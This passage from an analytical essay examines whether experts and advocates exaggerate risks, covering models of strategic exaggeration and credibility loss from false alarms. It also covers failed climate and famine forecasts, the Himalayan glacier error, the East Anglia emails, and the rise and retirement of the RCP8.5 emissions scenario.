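An expert gains nothing by exaggerating if nobody believes her. *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements* (Hong and Zhao, 2014) describes a situation in which exaggeration sometimes works. In it, countries decide whether to join a climate treaty, and too few do, because each can benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. A news organisation or environmental group knows whether climate damage will be moderate or huge. If it exaggerates moderate damage, countries become too pessimistic, more of them join, and the world is better off.

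Hong and Zhao call this benefit ex post, meaning that it appears when they assess the exaggeration given that damage is moderate. They find that the effect is ambiguous ex ante, before anyone knows whether damage is moderate or huge. Countries know that the source may exaggerate, so they don't fully trust it when the damage really is huge, and fewer of them join the treaty when it matters most.

In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, damage is equally likely to be 20 or 100, and the source always reports 100. Countries that know this learn nothing from the report and plan for the average, 60. They overestimate moderate damage by 40 points and underestimate severe damage by the same amount. The exaggeration shifts some of their worry from the severe case to the moderate one without raising the average. This is worthwhile only if the extra members in the moderate case do more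 good than the missing members do harm in the severe one.

In *Information manipulation a good idea?*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk raised two objections. He asked how anyone could know that an exaggeration would produce the right amount of action, rather than take resources from something more useful, and how people would respond to the next campaign once they found out that the last one had misled them. The first objection applies even to an exaggeration that works. In the ten-person example, an expert who wanted the best outcome would have to multiply the damage by exactly ten, and a careless advocate could easily overshoot. The treaty model largely leaves out the second problem. Its countries expect manipulation from the start, so they never discover it, and there is no later campaign for them to distrust.

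Hong and Zhao replied to Lusk in an email, part of which he published in *Information manipulation revisited*. They said that their "rationale" for exaggeration was meant to explain why the media exaggerate, not to endorse it, and repeated that exaggeration could be harmful because of lost credibility. This is a fair account of their results, but Lusk's reading was understandable because their article had listed "information manipulation" as a "novel mechanism" alongside taxes and quotas.

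Other critics went further. In *Media bias and the climate issue* (2014), Hong and Zhao complained about a Townhall magazine article headlined "Academics 'Prove' It's Okay To Lie About Climate Change". Mises Wire's *Exaggerating the Damage Caused by Climate Change* quoted their abstract up to the claim that manipulation would enhance global welfare but left out the next sentence, where they call the effect ambiguous. Schneider's critics had shortened his words in much the same way. Mises Wire also took Hong and Zhao's article as a plain statement that climate scientists and the media exaggerate. It did quote a passage criticising the IPCC for accentuating the negative, but Hong and Zhao's model only explains why someone might exaggerate and isn't evidence that anyone did.

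### How a false alarm affects the next warning

Answering Lusk's question about the next campaign requires a model in which listeners remember earlier campaigns. The illustrative model here uses numbers chosen for simplicity, not taken from any study. A danger is real 20% of the time. A quarter of advocates warn whether or not it is real. The rest are honest. They always warn when the danger is real, and they warn by mistake 10% of the time when it isn't.

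Imagine 1,000 cases, each with a different advocate who is new to the listener. In 200 of them the danger is real, and every advocate warns. In the other 800, 200 advocates warn because they always do, and 60 of the 600 honest ones warn by mistake. Only 200 of the 460 warnings are true, so a warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 43%. If every advocate were honest, it would rise to 71%. The minority who always warn therefore reduce belief in honest advocates' warnings by 28 percentage points, because the listener can't tell the two groups apart.

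Suppose the danger turns out not to be real. Of the 260 false alarms, 200 came from advocates who always warn, so the chance that this speaker is one of them rises from 25% to 77%. The speaker's next warning then raises belief in a new danger only from 20% to 24%. After a second false alarm, the chance that the speaker always warns is 97%, and a third warning has almost no effect on belief.

| | Chance that the speaker always warns | Belief in the danger after a warning |
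|---|---|---|
| Before any false alarm | 25% | 43% |
| After one false alarm | 77% | 24% |
| After two false alarms | 97% | just over 20% |

A listener who takes precautions once a danger seems 30% likely would act on the first warning but ignore the second, even if the second were true. However, belief never drops below the original 20%, so this kind of distrust can make a warning useless but can't make the danger seem less likely than it did before. Belief would fall below 20% only if listeners treated a distrusted speaker's warning as evidence of safety, or reacted against the speaker for some other reason.

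An advocate can protect her credibility by sometimes not warning. In this example, a speaker who stays silent even once must be honest, because exaggerators always warn. Her next warning then raises the audience's belief in it to 71%. Schneider's nuclear winter article is similar evidence of honesty, because it made a threat look smaller.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes a listener who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Such a person gains by giving accurate and valuable information, because it builds a reputation, but in some situations benefits more from exploiting that reputation. An advocate might therefore describe small risks carefully for years and exaggerate only the one she cares about most. A good record is still evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence when the stakes are much higher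 than before. An advocate who believes that everyone may soon die, for example, might not care much about her reputation afterwards.

Honesty does not always improve a forecaster's reputation, either. One who wants to seem well informed may report what listeners expect a well-informed person to say, even if her own evidence suggests something different.

The example also assumes that listeners judge each speaker separately and know how many advocates always warn. If other people's false alarms convinced them that half of all advocates always warn, a first warning from an honest newcomer would raise their belief to only 31%, rather than 43%. Doyle expects climate alarm to harm AI researchers in this way. Surveys of trust, discussed later, are needed to measure any such loss among real audiences.

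### When a warning is only a probability

A false alarm is easy to recognise if a forecaster said a disaster would happen and it didn't, but much harder if they gave it a 10% chance. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction in the next decade at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The first is giving survival a 99% chance and the second 90%. If humanity survives, a listener who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the first, but only by 99 to 90, which raises her confidence in the 1% estimate from 50% to 52%.

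If both forecasters repeated their figures every decade, humanity would have to survive 31 decades before the listener could be 95% confident in the lower figure. Events are therefore unlikely to expose an advocate who privately believes 1% but says 10%, and an honest forecaster who says 10% should lose little trust when no catastrophe occurs.

Many listeners probably remember a warning of a 10% chance of disaster as a prediction that disaster would happen, and count every quiet year against the person who made it. An honest forecaster could then lose as much trust as an advocate who always warns of disaster, even if 10% was the right figure.

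## Climate catastrophe forecasts with dates that passed

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, examined 79 forecasts of climate-related apocalypse, the earliest from around the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them (61%) had passed uneventfully. If people trust those who warn of disaster less after each quiet year, these forecasts may have weakened climate campaigners' credibility.

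### Seventy-nine forecasts

The eleven forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and the other 68 put it an average of 21 years away. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release about the study, concludes that the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out", but this is true only of the averages. Even if all eleven early forecasts had expired by 2020, at least 37 of the later ones must have expired too, so more than half of the later forecasts allowed 20 years or less. The rest must have had much later dates to bring the average up to 21.

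About 43% of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half. Rode and Fischbeck also counted the search results for each forecast and found fewer for those that mentioned uncertainty. They suggest that the media may favour non-scientists because journalists dislike uncertainty rather than science.

This gives some support to Schneider's assumption that scientists lose their audience when they include caveats. But fame could also explain the pattern. Prince Charles, one of the forecasters in the study, would attract more coverage than an unknown oceanographer however either phrased a warning. Search results also include pages that mock failed forecasts, and a confident forecast with a definite date is easier to mock.

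A deadline for preventing a catastrophe can pass without proving the forecast wrong. If a speaker says in 2009 that the world has eight years to prevent a collapse, an uneventful 2017 doesn't refute him, because he predicted only that it would then be too late to act. But if he later announces a new deadline, he contradicts his claim that the first was the last chance. According to the press release, Prince Charles repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act in time, and Rode and Fischbeck report that he later announced a new deadline.

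Fischbeck compares the record of failed forecasts to the boy who cried wolf, and says that after many failures he might not take the next forecast seriously. This is an inference, because he and Rode studied forecasts and their visibility but did not measure anyone's trust. A listener who judges each speaker separately may stop believing Prince Charles but still believe a climate scientist.

Rode and Fischbeck explain how the damage to credibility might spread. Forecasters often tie a physical change, such as a rise in sea level, to a human disaster, such as catastrophic flooding, but the disaster also depends on what people do to protect themselves. If they build sea walls and the flood never comes, the public may wrongly conclude that the scientists were mistaken about sea level. Rode and Fischbeck therefore advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-term forecasts regularly and to state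 their uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate the forecasts are. Tetlock's project on smaller AI disasters follows similar reasoning. However, Rode and Fischbeck also found that cautious forecasts get less attention.

### Ehrlich's famines

The press release calls Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who joined Schneider in proposing a bet to Simon, a serial failed forecaster. His best-known forecast predates Earth Day and concerned food rather than climate, and its wording varies between sources. In December 1967, the Montreal Gazette's *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967) reported his view that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death between 1970 and 1985. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) gave an earlier end date. He declared the battle to feed humanity over and wrote that the world would undergo famines "in the 1970's", with hundreds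 of millions starving "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich extended the period to "the 1970s and 1980s" and dropped the word "famines" from the sentence. He also raised his estimate of current deaths from starvation, from at least three and a half million in the year of the first edition to at least ten million in each year of the 1970s. At that rate, 200 million people would die over two decades without any increase in hunger, which made the forecast much easier to fulfil. He wrote in both editions that "the next nine years will probably tell the story", so the revision moved that deadline back by about three years.

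Both editions also said that nothing could prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate, but the rate fell.

Ehrlich gave a false number, but he probably believed it. The *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) recounts that he backed his views on scarcity with money, betting Simon that the prices of five raw materials he chose would rise. All five fell. He and his wife Anne also had only one child, though he wrote that they "would have loved to have two". Both facts suggest that his alarm was at least partly sincere, though neither proves that he expected hundreds of millions of deaths. *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), a hostile obituary in the Washington Examiner, remarks that his new career "paid pretty well", which is a possible motive for exaggerating but doesn't show what he believed.

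In the last chapter of the 1968 edition of *The Population Bomb*, titled "What if I'm wrong?", Paul Ehrlich considered that he might be mistaken, but he expressed no such doubt on the opening page. Forty years later, in a passage on the Environment & Society Portal, he and Anne Ehrlich called the book useful "despite its flaws". Critics complained that he never admitted his predictions of mass death might have been wrong. Schneider, by contrast, withdrew his early estimate of global cooling within a few years.

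Ehrlich's public career continued after the failure. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026) says that he won two major awards in 1990 and appeared in a *60 Minutes* report on environmental disaster as late as 2023. The awards don't show that people still trusted his famine forecasts, since he also had a distinguished record in biology, but broadcasters still wanted his warnings. His error may have harmed other people more than it harmed him. The *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

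### "We have 12 years"

On 8 October 2018, the Guardian ran the headline *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). The new IPCC report it referred to had not predicted a catastrophe in 2030.

The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) estimated that people had already warmed the planet by about 1°C since pre-industrial times. If warming continued at the current rate, it would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. To keep it near 1.5°C, the world would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The year 2030 was therefore both the early end of the range for reaching 1.5°C and a date by which emissions had to be much lower. The risks increase with each fraction of a degree, so catastrophe does not suddenly begin at 1.5°C.

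Watts began his article by saying that a dozen years were left to keep warming to 1.5°C, and that even half a degree more would significantly worsen the risks of drought, floods, extreme heat and poverty. This is much closer to the report than the headline. Other outlets also compressed the finding. One, quoted in a press round-up by Carbon Brief (2018), gave the world "barely 10 years to get climate change under control". This compression was avoidable, since Chestney and Chung (2018) put the range of 2030 to 2052 in the first sentence of their Reuters article. Even a campaign group's summary, Climate Action Network's *Overview briefing on the IPCC Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C*, gave a range of 2030 to 2050.

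The IPCC itself had drawn attention to 2030. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Global Warming Report, an ‘Ear-Splitting Wake-Up Call’ Warns UN Chief* (2018) reproduces a tweet in which the panel quoted one of its co-chairs as saying that what happened before 2030 was "critical". She had called reaching net zero by 2050 the most important finding.

The main problem here is that the outcome was misunderstood. The IPCC gave a date for cutting emissions, which readers of the headline could easily take as a countdown to disaster. Nothing in Watts's opening suggests he expected the world to end in 2030, and the scientists' published estimates do not support that reading either. The deadline has not yet passed, but when it does, people who remember only the headline may count it as another failed prediction, whatever has happened to the climate.

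### Six billion deaths

Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion, said in a BBC interview in August 2019 that climate change would bring the slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century, and that science predicted this. Six billion was more than three-quarters of the world's population at the time. Scientists who reviewed the claim for the fact-checking site Climate Feedback said that published research did not support it.

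Davidson and Kemp report in *Climate catastrophe* that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 1% chance to an even worse outcome, a climate disaster that kills at least 95% of humanity this century. A group of forecasters with strong records on ordinary questions put the chance that climate change would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1%. Davidson and Kemp don't trust such figures much, because they know of no strong evidence that forecasters can beat random guessing over decades. So the figures can't prove Hallam wrong, but they are far from his prediction that six billion people will die.

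Hallam presented his figure as a scientific prediction, but scientists had not predicted it. He could have described mass death as a possibility without making that mistake. Whether he believed the figure is harder to say. In 2024 a British court jailed him for his part in planning protests to block a motorway. People rarely risk prison for a danger they think is imaginary, so he was probably sincere about the threat, but he could have believed in it with a much lower figure in mind.

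Davidson and Kemp defend warnings of catastrophe in general. They distinguish "climate risk realists", who see catastrophe as possible and avoidable, from "doomists", who consider it imminent and inevitable. They cite Hallam as an example of Extinction Rebellion's more extreme warnings, but argue against rejecting such warnings outright, since the warnings counter false optimism. They concede that some activists have exaggerated scientific findings, and suggest that pessimists could say openly that they are acting *as if* collapse were certain. Saying this would be honest but would give up the claim to scientific authority that made Hallam's figure striking.

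### Whether the deadline worked

An essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the "12 years" headline an "obvious misrepresentation" but says that the activism around the 1.5°C target "arguably, worked". The concession carries some weight because the essay is otherwise very critical of climate advocates, including for their use of RCP8.5, an implausibly high emissions scenario. It describes how the youth campaign Sunrise Movement and larger groups such as the Sierra Club took up the target. President Biden endorsed it soon after taking office in 2021, and his administration later passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with its large subsidies for clean energy.

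The deadline came before the law and may have helped to produce it, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. Governments had already included the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement in 2015, three years before the headline, so Biden could have adopted it without any countdown. The law also needed a Democratic president and Senate. It passed the Senate in 2022 only because the vice-president broke a tie, and losing one more seat could have stopped it regardless of what activists said. But with a margin that narrow, even a small contribution from motivated young campaigners might have been decisive.

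The contents of the law offer slightly better evidence. Asterisk points out that most of the spending went to technologies already on the market, such as solar panels, onshore wind and electric vehicles, in the belief that they could meet near-term targets. Someone who thought time was short would favor these over research that might pay off in 2045, but so would a politician who wanted visible results before the next election or a company that already made solar panels.

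Even if a deadline did help, it may have been the accurate one. "Cut emissions by nearly half by 2030" is also urgent, and the IPCC's findings support it. Asterisk reports a defence of climate targets on the grounds that policymakers need some common goal to coordinate around, even if no natural threshold exists. This justifies choosing a somewhat arbitrary number and being open about it. Defending the headline would require evidence that the word "catastrophe" persuaded voters or legislators whom the accurate deadline would not have, for example from a comparison of similar groups who had seen one version or the other.

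### Forecasts that people can only see fail

Rode points out that people can see how a truly apocalyptic forecast turns out only when it fails. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 10% chance of destruction by a certain date, the people on about 900 of them would survive to see that a forecast of doom was wrong, while nobody on the other 100 would be left to record that it was right. Every surviving civilisation will therefore find that all its expired forecasts of extinction failed, even if the risk was real and the forecasters had estimated it correctly.

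This excuses only failed forecasts of catastrophes that would kill everyone or destroy all records, because any other catastrophe would leave evidence that the forecast was right. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have survived to say that Ehrlich was right. Even the catastrophe Hallam forecast would leave many witnesses.

A collection of apocalyptic forecasts is as selective as a newspaper that quotes only the most alarming experts, so it can't show that climate scientists as a whole overestimate danger. The opposite mistake is to judge forecasters only on disasters that happened, which the statisticians Sebastian Lerch and Tilmann Gneiting call the "forecaster's dilemma". Lerch explains in Terra Daily's *Evaluating forecasts of extreme events* that under this standard, "predicting a disaster every time becomes a worthwhile strategy".

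Suppose there are five disasters in 100 years. A forecaster who warns every year will predict all five, while a more careful one who warns in only ten of the years might predict four. The first forecaster looks better if we count only the disasters each predicted, but 95 of her 100 warnings were false, compared with six of the second forecaster's ten. Counting only false alarms would favor a forecaster who never warns at all, so a fair comparison has to include every year. Lerch and Gneiting recommend that forecasters give a probability for each possible outcome, so that others can score every forecast and still give extra weight to extreme events.

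A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, under the Montreal Protocol, so it would be unfair to count the layer's survival against the scientists who had said it was in danger. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster, so the claim needs checking. It is plausible if the forecaster said beforehand what would avert the harm, people then did it, and the harm shrank as a result. The IPCC's estimate applies only if warming "continues to increase at the current rate", so it would not be proved wrong if countries cut emissions sharply and warming slowed.

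Ehrlich can't defend his forecast of mass starvation by saying that his warning helped to prevent it. He accepted that efforts to grow more food could save many lives, but he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die despite any such programme. If his warning did help to prevent those deaths, he was wrong to say that it was too late to prevent them.

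## Charges of exaggeration against official climate science

A listener could dismiss Ehrlich or Hallam without doubting anyone else, but the IPCC speaks for a whole field. Governments plan around its reports, and critics who accuse climate scientists as a group of exaggerating look there for proof. They most often cite a false date for when the Himalayan glaciers would disappear, a set of stolen emails, and RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that many researchers called "business as usual".

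### The Himalayan glaciers

In its 2007 report on the likely effects of climate change, the IPCC said that Himalayan glaciers were shrinking faster than any others. It added that if the present rate continued, the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". No peer-reviewed research supported the date. A hostile commentary in Project Syndicate in early 2010 traced it to a report by the conservation group WWF, which had repeated one researcher's speculation.

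The Indian government suggested in 2009 that the glaciers were in better shape than the IPCC claimed. Rajendra Pachauri, the panel's chairman, dismissed this as "voodoo science". Glaciologists who had not worked on the chapter, including Graham Cogley of Trent University in Canada, then traced the references and found no solid source. Cogley also found a 1996 report that projected a drastic shrinkage of glaciers outside the polar regions by 2350, so someone may have misplaced a digit. In January 2010 the IPCC conceded that its estimate was "poorly substantiated".

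A few days later, the British newspaper the Mail on Sunday quoted Murari Lal, a coordinating lead author of the chapter, as saying that he and his colleagues had known the date had no peer-reviewed source but had thought that highlighting it would "impact policy-makers and politicians". Lal denied having said this. Project Syndicate nevertheless repeated the quotation as fact and used it to support a general charge that the IPCC exaggerated "in order to make politicians take note".

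If Lal did say it, the quotation would show that he lowered his standards of evidence for a claim he found useful, which is still a fault in a scientific assessment. It wouldn't show that he exaggerated strategically, because he could have known the source was weak, wanted politicians to act on the claim, and still believed it. The date also appeared in a regional chapter of a report of more than 900 pages, not in the short summary that politicians read, which fits poorly with the alleged motive.

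Project Syndicate lists other weak claims from the same part of the IPCC's work, including one that rain-fed crop yields in some African countries could halve by 2020. It traces this to a single unreferenced bullet point in a think tank's report. All the mistakes on its list make climate change look worse, but that would suggest bias only if the list were a fair sample, and a critic looking for alarming errors would not have listed reassuring ones.

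The IPCC lost some credibility with at least one important audience, the Indian government, because of the glacier error. Its environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, announced plans for a national body to assess climate change, and said that he was for climate science but not "climate evangelism". Pachauri's insult probably contributed to this. The government had raised a correct objection and received abuse in reply, so it had reason to doubt how the panel would treat future objections.

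### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics claimed the messages showed scientists conspiring to manipulate data, and called the affair "Climategate".

If climate scientists privately thought the danger was smaller than they claimed, years of emails between colleagues would probably show it, and whoever released the emails had every reason to include the most damaging ones. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that several investigations, including one by the US Environmental Protection Agency, found nothing to support the charge of manipulation. They also concluded that the emails did not undermine the IPCC's finding that people are warming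 the planet.

Some criticism of the scientists was justified. In the most notorious email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some of the tree-ring records that researchers use to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. These records wrongly implied cooling since about 1960. Jones had prepared a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report that joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring estimates without showing where the switch occurred. A review led by Sir Muir Russell, a former British civil servant, concluded in 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt, but that the graph was misleading because nothing on it explained the splice. The review also criticised the unit for resisting requests for information.

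Jones left out an important caveat. If the tree rings failed to register recent warming, they might also have failed to register warm periods centuries ago, and readers could not have known about this problem from the graph.

Survey findings seem to conflict on how the affair affected public trust. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) used national surveys of Americans from before and after the leak and found that it had significantly reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The Stanford group found almost no change over a longer period. The share of Americans with at least moderate trust in scientists' statements about the environment was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020.

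Both results can be true, because few people followed the affair. In June 2010 about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the emails. Of those, 71% could not recall any details, so only about one American in ten could say anything about what the emails contained. About 9% said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Americans who match these figures, 720 have at least moderate trust in scientists before the leak and 280 do not. Afterwards, 90 say that the emails show scientists to be untrustworthy. If all 90 come from the 280 who already had little trust, the share with at least moderate trust stays at 72%, though those 90 may now trust scientists even less. If 45 of them come from the 720, the share drops to 67.5%, which a modest recovery over the next ten years could reverse. The Stanford measure also misses anyone who went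 from complete to moderate trust, since both count as "at least moderate".

The Stanford group says trust did not waver after 2009. Its two percentages can't establish that by themselves, because they are fourteen years apart and trust could have dipped in between. They are evidence against a lasting collapse, though. Project Syndicate wrote in 2010 that the public was growing "steadily less trusting". If that decline had continued, the 2020 figure would have been much lower.

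The glacier error seems to have harmed trust among people who knew almost nothing about it. A quarter of Americans remembered hearing of mistakes in the IPCC's report, but 81% of those could recall no details, so only about 5% of Americans could. Yet 13% said that people should not trust the IPCC's reports. At least 8% of Americans therefore distrusted the reports without being able to say what was wrong with them. Some had probably distrusted the IPCC all along. Others may have remembered only that it had made a mistake, in which case a careful correction would not have reached them.

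Suspicion of scientists' motives was more common than either scandal would explain. The Stanford group found that in June 2012, 35% of Americans thought that scientists who blamed people for global warming had reached that conclusion dishonestly, for economic or political reasons, and 49% thought the same of scientists who rejected that conclusion. Many people evidently expect scientists on any side of a political argument to have a motive, much as listeners in cheap-talk models expect speakers to.

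### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

To estimate how hot the planet will get, climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on things like population growth and the price of solar panels. Nobody can predict these for a whole century, so researchers write scenarios, each a consistent story about one possible future, and run their models on several of them.

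RCP8.5 was the highest of four standard scenarios that modellers used from about 2011. The number is the radiative forcing it reaches by 2100, meaning the extra energy the changed atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world with a large population, slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. The IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was that the scenario would warm the planet by 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C.

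A 2017 paper cited by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) in *Factcheck* calculated that such high emissions would require coal use to grow five-fold by 2100, which it judged "exceptionally unlikely". Critics have sometimes given higher figures, as when the magazine Asterisk put the increase at six-fold per person. Because the scenario also has a fast-growing population, total coal use would then rise much more than the 2017 paper found, so the magazine has probably mistaken a total for a per-person figure.

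The scenario's creators intended it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, meaning that about a tenth of those scenarios were higher. That share is easily mistaken for a 10% probability, but researchers do not write scenarios in proportion to how likely they are.

The phrase "business as usual" also came from RCP8.5's creators. Kummer (2015), a critic writing on Judith Curry's blog, quotes Riahi and colleagues describing the scenario as "a relatively conservative business as usual case". They seem to have meant a world in which governments do nothing about the climate and technology improves slowly. Modellers call such a scenario a baseline and measure the effect of a policy against it. Almost everyone else takes "business as usual" to mean what will happen if things go on as they are.

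These two meanings of "business as usual" differ when conditions are already changing. By the 2010s many governments had climate policies and solar power was getting cheaper, so a scenario without either no longer matched reality. But Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, found that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts focused on RCP8.5, and that people often called it "business as usual". People had come to treat the worst case as the expected one, often without anyone stating a false number. A newspaper could accurately report a study's finding that a coastline would flood under "business as usual", and its readers would conclude that the flood was coming.

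Researchers had innocent reasons to use the scenario. When Riahi and colleagues published it, global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, so a future dominated by coal did not look absurd. A large increase in greenhouse gases also makes their effects easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. Even Kummer, who objected strongly to the label, called RCP8.5 an "essential worst case scenario", useful for cautious planning. Engineers designing a sea wall, for example, need to know about floods that probably won't happen.

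### How likely it was

In a 2020 commentary for *Nature*, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They thought existing policies would probably lead to about 3°C of warming. They also worried that people who saw 4°C or 5°C as the normal course of events might decide that the problem could not be solved.

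Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, and Justin Ritchie, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on coal, blamed scientific institutions more than individual researchers. Asterisk quotes their complaint that the IPCC "did not consider the plausibility of the socioeconomic assumptions" behind the scenarios. *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse*, from Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against net-zero policies, sums up Pielke's argument as "A stress test became a baseline". Banks use stress tests to find out whether they would survive a severe recession, and the mistake Pielke alleges is like treating such a test as a forecast of one.

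Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the RCP8.5 scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions to date were within 1% of what people had actually emitted. They also considered it the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and its emissions in 2100 still "highly plausible". Comparing totals is reasonable because warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide has accumulated. But critics replied that the totals matched only because the scenario's fossil fuel emissions were too high and its land-use emissions too low, and the two errors cancelled out.

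Most of the argument concerns the second half of the century, when the coal boom was supposed to happen, and a scenario can be a fair guide to 2050 even if it is a poor one to 2100. Emissions roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then grew more slowly. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle scenarios.

Schwalm and his colleagues' defence is still useful evidence about sincerity. In 2020, they argued in a leading journal, where anyone could challenge them, that RCP8.5 was realistic. Some of the people who called it business as usual were therefore probably sincere, even though they overestimated. Others may have kept the label because it produced more striking results, but showing that would require their private correspondence.

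### The executive order and the retirement of the scenario

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on federal agencies' use of science. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), begins by claiming that public confidence in scientists has fallen significantly over five years and that the government contributed by using science in misleading ways. It gives three main examples: guidance on reopening schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, a pessimistic projection for a species of whale, and the emissions scenario RCP8.5.

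The order is right that RCP8.5 rests on "highly unlikely assumptions", and that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. But it accuses the agencies only of using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is what RCP8.5 was for. It also offers no evidence that RCP8.5 reduced trust in scientists. The Stanford series can't provide that evidence, because its last figure is from 2020, when the supposed decline began. The pandemic, which affected everyone's daily life during those years, is a far more obvious cause than a technical scenario most people had never heard of.

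The order allows agencies to rely on highly unlikely scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent". Officials who read that last phrase broadly would still let the sea-wall engineer plan for the worst case, but a strict reading might forbid it.

Scientists themselves dropped the scenario in April 2026. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, which had succeeded RCP8.5 in the previous round, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) note that the paper cites the 2020 *Nature* commentary in support.

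Trump announced on social media in May that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, and replied that it does not own the scenarios and that the new paper came from the wider research community. This also corrects Asterisk, which says the IPCC constructed the original four scenarios. The panel was still involved to some extent, since Riahi and colleagues based their assumptions on an older IPCC scenario, known as A2, and refer readers to an IPCC report for how researchers chose the four.

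The scenario may always have been unrealistic, or it may only have become so. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new set, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but had become so because people slowed the growth of emissions. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work, told them that it had "never been a likely outcome". Both can be right, since an event with a 5% chance is plausible but unlikely.

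Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimates that SSP5-8.5 leads to about 4.6°C of warming by 2100 and current policies to about 2.9°C. He attributes about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference to real progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to the old baseline never having been very likely. By this estimate, people who took the label "business as usual" literally expected about 1°C too much warming, even before counting any progress.

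The new high scenario reaches 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with about half the total emissions of SSP5-8.5 from 2024 onwards. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, the consortium that builds such scenarios, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate may respond more strongly than the central estimate assumes. The present course also remains dangerous, as Van Vuuren expects it to lead to between 2.5°C and 3°C of warming.

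Net Zero Watch describes the change as the removal of a scientific prop for apocalyptic fears, but doesn't mention that van Vuuren and colleagues also ruled out the most hopeful futures. The lowest of the old scenarios assumed that the world would start cutting emissions quickly in 2020. It didn't, and keeping warming below 1.5°C throughout the century is no longer realistic. The scenario writers had been too pessimistic at one end of the range and too optimistic at the other, as one would expect from honest uncertainty. Other people used the scenarios in a one-sided way by calling the highest one "business as usual".

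A similar mistake could happen again. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that nobody formally assessed whether the new high scenario is plausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is subjective and decline to give any scenario a probability, but they say the high scenario pushes the boundaries of what is plausible and is probably less likely than those in the middle. Journalists who report studies based on the high scenario will need to repeat that caveat.

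### "Erring on the side of least drama"

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate climate change rather than exaggerate it, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They compared the IPCC's past projections with what had happened since and found that the panel had underestimated change more often than it had overestimated it.

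Their clearest example is sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank much faster than the models had predicted. Temperatures rose roughly as the IPCC expected, in the upper part of its range. The projections left out some dangers, such as the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release.

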